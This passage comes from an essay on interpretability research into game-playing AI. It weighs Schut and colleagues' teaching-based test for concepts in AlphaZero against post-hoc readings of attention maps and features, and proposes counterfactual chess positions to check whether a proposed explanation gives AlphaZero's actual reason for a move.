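Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can pass on to somebody else, who can then use it to solve a task. On this view, teaching is the test of whether there was a concept at all. A strong argument for this definition is that nobody can label a concept that people have yet to discover, so researchers who insisted on labels could only find what they already knew. The test can also show that a proposed concept isn't useful, provided there is a control group.

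Critics can reply that people easily find convincing stories. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) displays a Go network's attention in positions from two selected games and matches the bright areas to life and death, unsettled territory and a ladder. The matches look reasonable, but nobody had said beforehand which areas should be bright, so it's unclear what picture would have counted against the interpretation. Chess players' ratings of features have the same weakness. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) warns that looking for patterns in the boards that most activate an OthelloGPT feature easily leads to illusions, and instead uses statistics over 2,048 of them.

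Part of the disagreement is about what the researcher is claiming. If players get better results after learning an idea, that is good evidence that the idea is worth knowing in chess, whatever happens inside AlphaZero. It isn't enough to show that AlphaZero chose a move because of the idea, since a false account of AlphaZero's reasons can still be good advice. Papers can shift between these two claims, and the field has no common standard that rules this out. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, found that studies often use different concepts and standards of evidence.

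One of the grandmasters' puzzles shows how hard it is to choose between plausible explanations of a move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated to e3. Schut and colleagues explain that the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster gave other reasons: the pawn makes one of Black's pawn advances less attractive and gives White's g-pawn a target. A player could learn something from either explanation, but AlphaZero's choice may have depended on both or neither.

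Testing these explanations doesn't require a label. One could change the position so that the queen sacrifice fails but the pawn on h6 is still a target, then make a second version in which the sacrifice works but the pawn is no longer a target. AlphaZero's preference for g5 over e3 should weaken in the first version if the sacrifice matters, and in the second if the target matters. If the preference stays the same in both, neither explanation gives AlphaZero's reason for the move, even if both are useful to a chess player.
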